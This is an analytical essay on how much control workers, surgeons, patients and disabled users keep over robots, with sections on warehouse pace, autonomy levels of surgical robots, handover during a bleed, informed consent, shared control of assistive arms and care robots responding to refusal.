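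Defenders of robotic warehouses can argue that every job involves following instructions, that factory workers have kept up with assembly lines for over a century, and that some warehouse workers say they prefer these sites. That preference deserves weight, and it would be patronising to insist that workers ought to prefer walking to the shelves. But a worker who likes having the shelves come to her may still want them to come more slowly, and she can't express that by choosing between two warehouses.

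Most of the safety benefit probably does not depend on the fast pace. The robots do the heavy carrying whether a shelf arrives every 4 seconds or every 10. In the earlier example, a 10-second wait would still allow 200 picks an hour, twice as many as the walking picker makes. An employer could therefore slow the pace somewhat and keep most of the protection against severe injury. The fall in severe injuries is a good reason to use robots, but it does not justify the fastest pace they make possible.

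### Quota laws and a say in design

Some legislators have tried to control the pace directly. New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act requires productivity quotas to be transparent, and a later state law requires employers to run programmes that reduce strain injuries. Irizarry Aponte reports in *State Probes Alleged Amazon Safety Violations at Staten Island Warehouse* that in November 2026 the state's Labor Department began investigating whether an Amazon warehouse with about 6,000 workers had broken these rules. One worker complained that supervisors gave a target of 150 units an hour while managers privately called 250 the "new normal". Amazon says it complies with the law and does not use fixed quotas. The investigation has not yet established who is right.

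Amazon's answer points to a difficulty with laws that require employers to disclose quotas. A manager could judge workers against their colleagues without setting a fixed number, so they would still have to keep up but there would be no quota to disclose. A 2024 federal bill, described by Senator Edward Markey's office (2024), would go further and prohibit work-speed quotas that lead to high injury rates. Soteria's results give some reason to expect that a ban would help, since injury risk fell when Amazon stopped punishing slow work. But Amazon applied that policy itself, whereas a law would also need inspectors who could detect informal pressure.

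Workers could also help design the system. OnLabor cites Thomas Kochan, a professor of industrial relations at MIT, who argues that companies should design jobs and technology at the same time instead of choosing the technology first and fitting the jobs around it. Before designers settle on a layout, a picker could tell them which reach hurts after five hours. The George Mason account recommends rotating tasks and setting realistic performance goals, and workers would be well placed to judge both.

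Amazon says more than 200,000 employees used its Dragonfly tool to submit safety suggestions in 2025, such as better lighting on walkways and warnings about nearby forklifts. An operations employee came up with STARK, a robot that lifts full containers from conveyors onto carts, which people otherwise do by hand. Amazon tried it first in Barcelona and plans to use it at 15 European sites by 2027. Workers' ideas can therefore remove heavy and repetitive work, but none of these examples gives workers a say in how fast they are expected to work, and managers decide which suggestions to accept. At the Staten Island warehouse, workers complained that managers would not meet them to discuss a safety plan the workers had written.

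Amazon also says that employees may slow down or stop work if something does not feel right. This could restore some of the control over pace that pickers had when they walked, provided that the time does not count against their rate. If it does, a picker with a sore wrist has to choose between working through the pain and risking a warning from her manager. A company could test a stronger arrangement by letting workers' representatives approve changes to the expected rate at some warehouses, then comparing injuries and output with those at similar sites.

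Workers' influence also depends on how much the company needs them. Internal documents reported by the *New York Times* project that automation could let Amazon avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States by 2027 and 600,000 by 2033, according to JawaPos' *Amazon Kerahkan 1 Juta Robot di Gudang* (2026). These projections are not confirmed layoffs, although Nusca (2025) wrote of replacement in *Amazon just might replace 500,000 humans with robots*. Amazon also plans to add 25,000 jobs in Europe by the end of the decade, and says that warehouses with advanced robots need 30% more maintenance and engineering staff. That percentage leaves out the much larger number of people who pick and pack, so it does not show the net effect on jobs. Ticong reports that the average number of employees per site had already fallen to a 16-year low by 2025. In Capital's *Amazon a depășit un milion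 de roboți în depozite*, Greenwood warns that workers who lose control over the pace may also lose the bargaining power to negotiate a slower one.

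## How much surgical robots do by themselves

Most surgical robots that hospitals use on patients move only when a surgeon moves them. The best known is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a three-dimensional image from inside the patient and moves hand controllers. The robot's instruments copy her hand movements on a smaller scale and without the tremor. To remove a gallbladder, she finds the duct, positions the clip and makes the cut herself. By 2022, hospitals had installed almost 7,000 da Vincis and used them for over 10 million procedures (Nagy and Haidegger, *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, 2022).

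Other machines carry out a plan that a clinician has approved. The TSolution One robot's software plans a knee or hip replacement for the patient's anatomy. The robot then mills the bone while the surgeon watches the cutting tool and a monitor. CyberKnife aims radiation at tumours in the brain and spine under human supervision. In laser eye surgery, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the laser to the eye. The machine then cuts a flap in the cornea and removes tissue beneath it in a programmed sequence.

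These machines can follow a plan because their targets hardly change shape. A thigh bone looks the same in the operating theatre as it did in the scan. In *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022) consider planning before the operation unworkable for soft tissue because it moves and deforms. A surgeon removing a gallbladder has to keep making decisions as she uncovers the anatomy, while one who approves a milling plan can settle nearly everything in advance.

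### Counting the robots on the US market

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough count of these machines. The team downloaded records from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, covering two routes to market from January 2015 to December 2023. They also searched a database of device identifiers. One researcher screened 37,981 records by hand. The team identified 49 distinct robots and rated each by the highest level of autonomy it could reach.

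Of the 49 robots, 42 (86%) were classified at level 1, where the surgeon controls every movement. Four (8%) reached level 2, including AquaBeam, which removes prostate tissue with a jet of water once the treatment map is complete. Three (6%) reached level 3: a robot that proposes where to take prostate biopsies, a robot that harvests hair follicles for transplants, and TSolution One. None reached level 4 or 5. The FDA first cleared two of the level 3 robots in 2011 and the third in 2015, so the more recent growth in autonomy was at level 2.

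These percentages are shares of robot models, not of operations, so the da Vinci, with its millions of procedures, counts the same as a robot that few hospitals own. The figures also leave out everything the FDA has cleared since December 2023, so they can't show how far products have advanced in the past three years.

Lee and colleagues found clinical testing data for only 19 of the 49 robots, including all three at level 3 but just 13 of the 42 at level 1. They also found that two makers had told the FDA about machine-learning features, while three others advertised such features that the FDA's summary documents don't mention. A hospital checking whether a robot's behaviour was learned may therefore find that the brochure and the public record differ.

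### Why the same machine gets different levels

Two years after that review, *Surgery 4.0* described level 4 autonomy as an established clinical reality.

| Machine | Lee and colleagues | *Surgery 4.0* |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperated instruments | Level 1 | Level 1 |
| Robots that mill bone | Level 3 | Level 4 |
| Laser eye surgery | Not counted | Level 4 |
| Robots that deliver radiation | Excluded | Grouped with the level 4 examples |
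| Heart pacemakers | Not counted | Level 5 "in all but name" |

Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Lee and colleagues included only machines that manipulate an instrument inside the body, through a cut or a natural opening. That rules out radiation robots, which need no incision, as well as eye lasers. The review also did not search the FDA's approvals of high-risk devices, which include the lasers that reshape the cornea.

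Both papers discuss bone-milling robots, so their disagreement about these robots is over how to define the levels of autonomy. For Lee and colleagues, a level 3 robot proposes plans that the surgeon can choose from or revise, then carries out the approved one. A level 4 robot selects the best plan itself, adjusts it during the operation, and can finish even if the surgeon never steps in. *Surgery 4.0* gives more weight to whether the robot or the surgeon physically changes the tissue. It acknowledges that engineers programmed the robots' behaviour and that the robots did not learn it.

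Level 4 ratings also appear outside *Surgery 4.0*. Nagy and Haidegger give one to ROBODOC, an older robot that mills bone for hip replacements, though they rate the complexity of both its task and its surroundings at only 3 out of 5. Saeidi and colleagues describe a version of the scale in which a level 4 robot executes a complete procedure from a plan that a person approved, and bone milling arguably fits that definition. They also put the da Vinci at level 0, because the surgeon makes every motion. On that reading, many of the robots in the 86% would drop a level.

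The definitions used by Lee and colleagues are more informative about who decides, since they separate a robot that follows the surgeon's choice from one that makes the choice. *Surgery 4.0* points out that once milling starts, the surgeon can only watch and stop it, which matters for safety. Its pacemaker example is weaker. Public acceptance of pacemakers is little reason to accept an unsupervised robot that has to find a bile duct, because a pacemaker, though it acts for years with no clinician watching, performs one narrow task within settings that a doctor chose.

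### Reports of harm

The available figures on harm mostly concern teleoperated robots. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues, 2016) analysed 10,624 reports about robotic operations that the FDA received from 2000 to 2013. The reports included 144 deaths and 1,391 injuries. About three-quarters described malfunctions, such as electrical sparks from an instrument or broken pieces falling into the patient, with no reported injury.

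Nobody can calculate a reliable complication rate from such reports. Manufacturers and hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, but only if someone suspects the device. Some events never reach the FDA, and some reported deaths may have resulted from the patient's illness or the surgeon's technique. The reports do not record how many operations went well. The number of reports can rise because robots become more dangerous, because surgeons use them more, or because news of a lawsuit prompts people to report old cases.

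These records will become harder to interpret as robots become more autonomous. Suppose a robot suggests clipping the wrong duct, the surgeon agrees, and the robot clips it without malfunctioning. Because no part has broken, the hospital may record a surgical error and send no report about the device. To detect a pattern of such errors, investigators would need to know what the software had identified, what the surgeon saw and approved, and which movements the robot made by itself.

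### Sewing intestine in live pigs

Experimental robots do much more by themselves than the products on the market. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery*, a review published in the same month as *Surgery 4.0*, still names the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) as the most advanced preclinical example. Saeidi and colleagues built STAR to sew two open ends of intestine together (anastomosis), which requires stitches close and even enough to prevent leaks.

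STAR has one arm with a motorised suturing tool and another with a camera. The team first suspends the intestine in position with temporary stitches and attaches markers that the camera can follow in near-infrared light. The robot then works as follows:

1. A neural network tracks the markers and detects the pause between breaths, when the tissue is still.
2. The software proposes two patterns of stitches, discards any that would make the tool collide with tissue, and shows the rest to the operator, who selects one.
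3. The robot places a stitch, an assistant clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls it tight.
4. The camera measures the intestine again. If it has moved by more than 3 mm, the software prompts the operator to approve a new plan.
5. If a stitch misses, the operator adjusts the tool's position and repeats it.

STAR needed 0.17 corrections per stitch on artificial intestine that moved as if a patient were breathing. Surgeons needed 0.44 with a da Vinci and 1.03 with hand-held instruments. STAR also spaced its stitches more evenly, but it took 55 minutes on average, compared with 32 for surgeons using the da Vinci.

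The team then operated on four live pigs. STAR placed 86 stitches, of which 57 (66%) were right the first time. The operator had to adjust the other 29, by about 4 mm on average. To protect the animals, the team also had the operator fine-tune the robot's starting position and approve the firing of the needle. A surgeon sewed the intestine of a fifth pig with hand-held instruments, getting 12 of 21 stitches right the first time and finishing in 26 minutes. STAR averaged 62 minutes.

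A week later, the researchers removed the joined sections and raised the pressure inside them, up to a limit of 1.2 pounds per square inch. The surgeon's join and two of the robot's reached the limit, while the robot's other two leaked at 0.12 and 0.23. Saeidi and colleagues report an average of 0.69 for the robot's four joins and conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on measures that include leak-free joins. One pig sewn by hand is too few to establish whether STAR's joins leak more often. But two of the robot's four joins leaked at less than a fifth of the pressure that the surgeon's withstood, so the test is weak evidence that the robot's joins are as good as a surgeon's.

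The later review *Autonomous Robotic Surgery* rates STAR at level 3 because a person has to approve the plan. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2021) had themselves used "Conditional Autonomous" in the title of an earlier version of their paper, *Breaking Barriers in Robotic Soft Tissue Surgery*. The published title omits "Conditional", so a reader who saw only the title could easily miss how much the operator did.

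### Clipping and cutting a pig's gallbladder

Axel Krieger of Johns Hopkins University, one of STAR's developers, also worked on a robot that learns from demonstrations. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, *Science Robotics*, July 2025) describes how this robot clipped and cut the duct and artery of pig gallbladders outside the body. The task has 17 steps, in which the robot grasps tissue, places clips and cuts between them. The robot completed it without human intervention on all eight test gallbladders, none of which had been used in its training.

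SRT-H has two learned policies. The high-level policy uses the camera images to produce a short instruction in words for the next step, a possible correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag for whether the correction is needed. The low-level policy receives the correction if the flag is on and the instruction otherwise, and turns those words and the camera images into movements. Because the instructions are in ordinary language, a person can also guide the robot by speaking. The Robot Report gives "grab the gallbladder head" as an example.

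The project page for *SRT-H* reports about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders. Heise's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently* puts the recordings at 17 hours, so the average demonstration lasted three or four seconds and covered a single movement. In some demonstrations, the demonstrator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then recorded how to recover. These recordings help limit the compounding errors of imitation learning. The team also used a form of DAgger to refine the high-level policy with expert corrections.

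The corrections worked in the tests. In one video, the clip applier approaches the duct and the artery at once, and the high-level policy redirects it to one of them. In others, the robot overshoots its target or fails to grasp the gallbladder, then tries again. Without these corrections, a small slip early in the task could have ruined every later step.

The robot corrected all of these mistakes while they were still reversible. The researchers describe their aim as recovery from "small, non-critical mistakes". Clipping the wrong duct is a critical mistake, and the flag may stay off if both policies misidentify that duct as the correct one.

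### What eight successes prove

A robot could succeed on all eight gallbladders and still have a fairly high failure rate. If it fails with probability $p$ on each gallbladder, independently of the others, its chance of eight successes in a row is $(1-p)^8$. A robot that fails in one of every 12 operations on average would succeed on all eight about half the time.

To find the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

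$$(1-p)^8 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/8} \approx 0.31$$

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 31%. The true rate is probably lower, but the experiment cannot rule out any rate below 31% at that confidence level.

Counting each step separately does not strengthen the evidence for a whole operation. The robot completed 17 steps on each of eight gallbladders, or 136 steps in all, and the same calculation for 136 steps gives an upper bound of about 2.2% on the failure rate per step. But a patient needs all 17 steps to succeed, and with a 2.2% failure rate at each step, the chance of at least one failure is again about 31%.

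To show a failure rate below 1%, the team would need 299 successful runs in a row, and to show a rate below one in 1,000, it would need 2,995. A single failure would raise either number. Researchers could gather evidence faster by measuring near misses, such as how often the clip applier approached the wrong structure before the high-level policy redirected it. Near misses happen more often than failures, so a few dozen specimens could show whether a new version has fewer of them.

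Even with these limits, the eight successes showed convincingly that a learned policy can carry out a long surgical task, which is what the experiment was meant to test. Krieger calls it a "proof of concept" in Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*. He makes a broader claim in The Robot Report, where he compares STAR to a robot that drives along a mapped route and SRT-H to one that can "navigate any road, in any condition". The experiment used only eight specimens from healthy-looking pigs, which cover few of the conditions that a surgeon meets.

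### From a specimen to a patient

The calculation applies only to gallbladders like those in the test. The experiment did not include removing the gallbladder from the liver or the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, during which the surgeon identifies each structure. In a living patient, the tissue also moves with every breath. *Hey Siri! Perform a type 3 hysterectomy*, a review of autonomous surgery, lists other difficulties, such as the movements of the bowel, differences in anatomy between patients, and organs with textures so similar that they are hard to tell apart.

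Bleeding is probably the most important omission. Kim and colleagues stained some tissue with a red dye, and the robot still performed well although its training had not included tissue that looked like this. That is good evidence that it can handle a change of colour. But blood, unlike a stain, can spread, hide the duct and indicate that a vessel is open. If the red is blood from an artery, a robot that carries on as it did with the dye may do great harm. The designers would have to train it to distinguish blood from dye, and dead tissue provides little data for that.

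STAR placed 83% of its stitches correctly at the first attempt on artificial intestine but 66% in live pigs, even though the artificial intestine had moved too. Saeidi and colleagues attribute the extra corrections to swollen tissue that did not fit the tool's jaws, leaks of the gas that holds the abdomen open, and differences in the animals' size, among other causes. Most of these problems would be hard to foresee in bench tests. SRT-H adapts better than STAR to what its cameras detect, so its performance might fall less in living tissue, but only tests in living animals could establish that.

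In July 2026, surgeons operated on live pigs using humanoid robots. The surgeons controlled the robots, as they would a da Vinci, so this was teleoperation, although some reports presented it as a step in autonomy. The operations provide evidence about whether a humanoid's arms and hands are steady and precise enough for surgery. With SRT-H, software chose the movements, but the robot did not operate on a live animal. Neither a live patient nor a humanoid shape shows that a robot is autonomous, and a robot that looks like an ordinary set of instruments may be choosing where to cut.

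### Handing over during a bleed

A robot that works by itself inside a living patient will sometimes have to return control at a bad moment. Suppose the gallbladder robot has clipped and cut the artery, and one of the clips slips off. Blood starts to block the camera's view. One arm is pulling the gallbladder aside with a gripper, and another is holding scissors close to the main bile duct.

Nagy and Haidegger divide a handover into two tasks for the robot. It has to recognise the problem and alert the surgeon as early as possible, and then yield control safely. Recognition is difficult in this case because the robot may first detect only that it has lost sight of the duct. If it waits until it is certain that an artery is bleeding, the surgeon loses time, but if it alerts her whenever the image turns slightly red, she may start to ignore the alerts. She must also be able to take over without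 an alert, since she may notice the blood first.

With only a "take control" alert, the surgeon would have to work out the situation while the view got worse. The robot should report which step it has reached, where it placed each clip, what each instrument is holding and how tightly, and what it can no longer see. It also has to state what it will do if she does not respond, such as keeping its grip on the gallbladder and moving nothing else.

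The surgeon needs to know where the cut end of the artery and the main bile duct are, because a hurried clip in a pool of blood could close the duct. If the artery loses 2 millilitres of blood per second and she needs 30 seconds to take over, the patient loses 60 millilitres, which an adult can easily tolerate. The blood blocking her view is a more urgent danger than the blood loss, especially if the robot did the dissection. Nagy and Haidegger warn that a surgeon's awareness of the situation may decline while the robot works. The system could help by showing her the last clear image with the structures marked.

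Somebody also has to hold the instruments in the meantime. Marano, Barone and colleagues (2026), in *The robotic PIANO*, compare a calm phase of suturing with a sudden bleed. During the calm phase, it can make sense for one surgeon at the console to control the camera and several instruments. During the bleed, the same arrangement can fail if she tries to keep functions that colleagues at the bedside should take over immediately. Their framework is a way to think about such cases, and nobody has yet validated it. Applied to the gallbladder robot, it suggests transferring control one function at a time:

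| Function | Before the bleed | During the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the gallbladder aside | Robot | Robot, without moving | Robot, until the surgeon takes that arm |
| Clipping and cutting | Robot | Nobody | Surgeon |
| Moving the camera | Robot | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Suction | Bedside assistant | Bedside assistant | Bedside assistant |
| Switching to open surgery | Surgeon decides | Surgeon decides | Surgeon decides |

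The robot keeps holding the gallbladder because releasing it would let the organ fall back over the bleeding artery. The surgeon gets the camera first because she cannot use the other instruments safely until she can see. The scissors have to stay still until her hand controllers line up with them and she takes over.

This division fails if the robot breaks down. The bedside team may then have to detach the robot from the patient and reach the artery through an open incision. Marano and colleagues cite a study in which 30 participants practised emergency detachment over 12 cycles. Their readiness improved, but the study did not establish a benefit to patients.

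Marano and colleagues also propose that makers declare facts about every automated function before anyone uses it, including the conditions in which it works, how it can fail, how it hands over control, who may override it and who supervises it. For the gallbladder robot, the declaration might state that the robot clips only when it can see both the duct and the artery, and that the assistant may stop it without asking the surgeon. The team would then not have to settle these questions during the bleed, when any delay means more blood loss.

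Studies of surgical automation rarely test handovers, as Nagy and Haidegger point out. Nobody intervened in SRT-H's eight successful runs, so they included no handovers. STAR's operator took part often, but mainly to approve plans and correct missed stitches, not to take over in an emergency. Researchers could test a handover by starting a simulated bleed without warning while the robot works, then measuring how long the surgeon takes to stop it and whether she injures anything else. Comparing her with surgeons who had performed the whole operation by hand would show how much time and awareness she lost because of the automation.

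## What patients and people in care can decide

A patient under anaesthetic cannot stop or correct a surgical robot. She has to decide beforehand whether to have the operation, relying on what the surgeon tells her. Someone who steers a robotic arm from a wheelchair can change her mind at any moment, but this helps only if the arm follows her commands.

### What a surgeon should tell a patient

A patient who agrees to "robotic surgery" may picture a surgeon moving every instrument from a console, which is how most surgical robots work today. She has not agreed to let software choose where the clips go unless somebody told her it would. In *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had had operations, and eight did not even know whether a robot had been involved.

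The researchers asked participants which of 18 kinds of information they would need before deciding whether to have semi-autonomous surgery, in which a robot performs some actions without the surgeon controlling them. The table lists four of these, each with what a surgeon could say if a hospital ever offered SRT-H, the robot that clipped and cut pig gallbladders.

| Information | Participants who needed it | What the surgeon could say |
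|---|---|---|
| How the robot will be used | 98% | "I will expose the duct and artery. The robot will clip and cut them." |
| The team's experience | 86% | "I will watch throughout, and I have taken over from this robot in practice sessions." |
| Evidence that such robots work | 78% | "The published test used eight pig gallbladders outside the body." |
| Alternatives | 74% | "I can do the whole operation myself." |

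The evidence would probably alarm most patients, and it should, because eight successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 31%. Signing a consent form does not make that risk acceptable. A hospital has to decide whether a robot is safe enough to offer before it asks anyone to consent.

Participants compared the robot to a trainee, whose part in an operation they would also expect to hear about. Seventy percent wanted to know how many times the robot had performed the operation. Unlike a trainee's experience, a robot's record can become outdated when a software update changes how it behaves. A surgeon who quotes 500 successful operations should therefore add how many of them used the current version.

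Surgeons may also misjudge what matters to patients. In an earlier survey that Wu and colleagues cite, patients were more likely than surgeons to consider every type of information about robotic surgery essential. Patients also need a realistic alternative to robotic surgery. If they can avoid the robot only by waiting six months or travelling to another city, they have less choice in practice than they do on the consent form.

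### What patients hope and fear

The interviews took place by video between April and July 2025 and usually lasted 45 to 60 minutes. All the participants had been patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. The interviewers, who avoided the term "AI", described current robots, robots in development and several of their benefits, and then asked about decisions, consent and trust.

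Overall, 56% of participants were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing to have semi-autonomous surgery. The figure fell to 43% (46% in the paper's abstract) when the question specified that the robot would control the instruments, and to 14% for decisions that could cause a disability. People may agree to the general idea and then hesitate over what it involves, so a hospital should not treat the 56% as consent to any particular function. The sample was also small, at 50 people. Even if they had been a random sample of patients, the true figure could plausibly lie between 42% and 69%, and the researchers had contacted 572 people to find them. Hearing about the benefits first may also have raised the 56% figure.

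Participants hoped for more precise surgery, less tired surgeons and better access for small hospitals. One woman had travelled four hours for her operation. They worried about glitches, power cuts and hacking, and about surgeons no longer knowing how to finish an operation by hand. All the participants expected the surgeon to be in the room, which is hard to reconcile with the hope of bringing surgery to places that have no surgeons.

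Many also thought of robots as more "objective" than surgeons and therefore less likely to harm patients. This is partly right. A robot doesn't get tired, and STAR, the robot that sewed pig intestine, spaced its stitches more evenly than surgeons did. But if a robot's software mistakes one duct for another in a certain kind of scarred gallbladder, it may make the same mistake in every patient who has one.

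A robot may not treat all patients equally well. Brandão, Mansouri and Magnusson warn in their editorial for *Responsible Robotics* (2022) that models which are less accurate for some groups can make robots more likely to collide with people in those groups. Patients whose anatomy is rare in a surgical robot's training data could face a similar risk, though the editorial's example is not about surgery.

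Other surgical decisions have no objectively correct answer. Whether to accept a greater risk of disability for a better chance of removing a whole tumour, for example, depends on what the patient values. Wu and colleagues write in *Toward Autonomous Clinics* that a patient's preferences and tolerance help determine whether something a robot can do is clinically appropriate.

### Blending a person's commands with a robot's

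People who cannot move their arms well can use a robotic arm to eat, drink and pick things up. Steering it is slow, because the arm can move in more directions than a joystick can command at once. In shared control, software predicts what the user is trying to do and blends its own command with hers:

$$u = (1-a)\,u_{person} + a\,u_{robot}$$

Here $u$ is the velocity the arm receives, and $a$ is the robot's share of the command. When $a = 0$ the user teleoperates the arm, and when $a = 1$ the robot moves by itself.

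Suppose two cups stand 40 cm in front of the gripper, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. The user wants the left cup. To reach it, she should command 8 cm/s forwards and 6 cm/s to the left, but she pushes the joystick a little inaccurately and commands only 4 cm/s to the left. Without help, the gripper would be 10 cm to the right of the cup after five seconds.

If the robot correctly predicts the left cup and $a = 0.5$, the gripper moves left at 5 cm/s and ends up only 5 cm away, so she has half as much to correct. If the robot predicts the right cup, the same push gives

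$$0.5 \times (-4) + 0.5 \times 6 = 1,$$

and the gripper drifts to the right at 1 cm/s while she is pushing left. She can push harder, but if the joystick allows at most 10 cm/s sideways, the gripper will move left at only 2 cm/s. Once $a$ exceeds 0.625, even a full push cannot move it left until the prediction changes.

Many systems increase $a$ as the software becomes more confident about the goal, which makes a confident mistake the hardest to resist. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAPS*, tried three other rules with a learned policy. One used a fixed share of 0.5 whenever the person moved the controls. Another gave the person complete control at those moments. The last calculated the share from the angle $\theta$ between the two commands:

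$$a = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6\cos\theta}}$$

This formula reduces the robot's share when the person pushes the opposite way. In the cup example, however, both commands point mostly forwards, so the robot's share would be about 94% even though it had predicted the wrong cup. The user could regain control by pushing straight to the left, which would cut the robot's share to about 3%, but she would have to learn to do this.

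Fourteen people without disabilities tested the rules in simulation, and thirteen of them also used a real arm. On the real arm, the robot alone succeeded in 8.3% of attempts and teleoperation in 34.5%. Giving the person complete control whenever she moved the controls had the highest success rate, 77.4%, and participants were active less than half the time. The fixed blend did well on the real arm but no better than teleoperation in simulation, probably because one simulated task required a long movement that went against the robot's prediction.

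Powered wheelchairs and exoskeletons, which are motorised frames that a person wears, can share control with their users. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025) describes a division of work in which the user decides what to do and keeps final authority, while the machine handles stability and obstacles. A wheelchair that predicts its user's intention wrongly might steer through a doorway when the user wanted to stop beside it and reach the light switch. A wrong prediction is more serious in an exoskeleton, because the machine moves the user's own leg.

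### Whether better performance satisfies users

The same review claims that studies consistently find shared control more satisfying than either manual or fully automated control, but results from experiments with disabled users are more mixed.

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robotic arm over three weeks. One group commanded each movement, while the other clicked on an object on a screen and the arm fetched it. The automatic mode took much less effort, but satisfaction did not increase correspondingly. An earlier report on the research, Kim, Hazlett and colleagues' *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, gives average satisfaction scores of 2.00 for the automatic mode and 2.19 for the manual one, on a scale from −3 to +3.

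With ten people, such a small difference could easily be due to chance, and each person used only one mode, so nobody compared the two. The study is therefore weak evidence that people prefer manual control, but better evidence that less effort does not automatically bring more satisfaction. In the automatic group, people who had needed more clicks were much less satisfied, while in the manual group satisfaction hardly varied with performance, perhaps because users forgive their own clumsiness more readily than the robot's.

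In *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020) had a robot feed fruit to ten people with mobility impairments. In one mode, the user chose how the fork picked up the fruit and how and when it approached the mouth. In the others, the robot took over one of these choices, sometimes with errors the researchers had introduced deliberately. Participants showed no statistically significant preference among the modes. Those with more severe impairments gave higher ratings on the questions about autonomy, perhaps because they had more to gain. One participant estimated that eating a single piece of fruit by teleoperating an arm would take him 45 minutes, compared with an average of 1.5 minutes in the study.

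Another participant wanted to give one command, control the speed, and leave every other decision to the robot. A single scale from less to more autonomy cannot represent that preference.

Newer studies are more favourable to automation:

- In *Bimanual High-Density EMG Control for In-Home Mobile Manipulation by Users with Quadriplegia* (2026), people controlled a mobile robot at home through electrical signals from their muscles. By the last day, shared control was faster than teleoperation and users rated it easier to use, with a similar workload. It saved the most time when the robot had to travel between rooms.
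- An expert user with quadriplegia who tried the system built by Zhou and colleagues succeeded at least as often with shared control and finished tasks sooner. This result concerns performance, so it does not establish that the user was more satisfied.
- In *Voluntary Triggering of Shared-Autonomous Prosthetic Control via IMU-Based Motion Gestures* (2026), participants rated an automatic prosthetic hand fairly highly although it was less accurate, apparently because it took less work. The novelty of the hand may have inflated these ratings.

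One reason for the mixed results may be the sense of agency, the feeling that one's actions cause what happens. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) asked 24 people from the general population to grasp objects with a robot arm while the robot's share of control varied. As that share increased, the arm took a shorter path but participants felt less in control. The researchers caution that disabled users may experience this differently. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) cites evidence that perceived control affects whether physically disabled people intend to use a care robot.

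Designers can let users set $a$ themselves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, tried this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. All 17 settled on a level of assistance, though some chose settings that did not give the best performance. Collier and colleagues also gave their participants a dial, which started at 0.5. The average setting stayed at or near 0.5 in just over half of the trials, and in two-thirds the participant did not touch the dial during the task. Designers therefore still influence the user's choice through the starting value, and might do better to ask each user about the setting during training than to rely on her to adjust it while reaching for a cup.

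### When a care robot's user refuses

An assistive arm does what its user wants, at least when it predicts her intention correctly, but a care robot may have instructions that conflict with its user's wishes. Suppose a robot in an older woman's home brings her medicine and follows her from room to room. One morning she refuses a tablet. That evening she walks towards a steep staircase where she has fallen before. The robot could remind her, try to persuade her, alert a carer or block her way.

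A reminder interferes least with a patient's choices. She may have forgotten her tablet or a loose step, and a reminder helps her do what she already wants. But if she has heard it and still refuses, repeating it every five minutes pressures her to give in. She may also have a good reason to refuse, such as nausea or new instructions from her doctor, so the robot should record the refusal and let her explain it.

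A robot can respect the woman's judgement while persuading her if it gives her true reasons to weigh, such as that missing the tablet may raise her blood pressure, but not if it acts hurt when she says no. In *Knowledge Isn't Power*, Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) describe experiments in which a robot got people to help it for nearly 30% longer by using a script adapted to their culture, and others in which people followed a robot's bad advice, such as pouring orange juice over a plant. They argue that robots with lifelike behaviour trigger social instincts that people may be unable to resist even when they know how the robot works. If so, telling the woman at the start that the robot only simulates feelings is not enough, and the designer should leave out the simulated disappointment.

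Nurses also use warmth and gentle pressure to get patients to take their medicine, but a nurse can notice that a patient is frightened, reconsider and call the doctor. The robot's script only imitates the relationship a nurse has with the patient.

Alerting a carer brings in someone who can find out why the woman refused. But it also means the robot reports on her in her own home, and she may start hiding tablets from it. How soon it should send an alert depends on the medicine, since missing one vitamin pill matters much less than missing one dose of an epilepsy drug. The woman could settle this in advance, for instance by agreeing that the robot will call her daughter after two missed doses. She should be able to change the agreement later, because otherwise her earlier consent would be used to overrule her.

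The case for blocking her is strongest at the stairs, where a fall could kill her before anyone answers an alert. There is almost no case for making her take the tablet, because a competent adult may refuse treatment and the robot would have to use force. Even at the stairs, the robot will often be wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 of her trips would end in a fall, and that the software recognises 90% of dangerous trips but also flags 5% of safe ones. Over 1,000 trips, the robot would block about 50 safe ones and have a 90% chance of preventing the one fall. If she uses the stairs ten times a day, it would block her needlessly about every other day. She could also trip over a robot standing at the top of the stairs, and in a fire it could trap her.

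If an older woman understands the danger of climbing the stairs and wants to go up to her own bedroom, her care robot should warn her, perhaps turn on the light, and let her pass. People take risks in their own homes all the time, and they don't lose the right to do so by growing old or accepting help.

The case changes if she has dementia and cannot understand the danger. Clinicians normally assess capacity for a particular decision at a particular time. They check whether the person can understand the relevant facts, remember them long enough to weigh them, and communicate a choice. She might be unable to judge the stairs at night but able to decide what to eat or whom to see. A robot that treated a diagnosis of dementia as permission to overrule her on everything would take away decisions she can still make. The robot also should not assess her capacity itself, because confusion may come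 from an infection or a bad night's sleep, and a person who knows her is more likely to recognise this.

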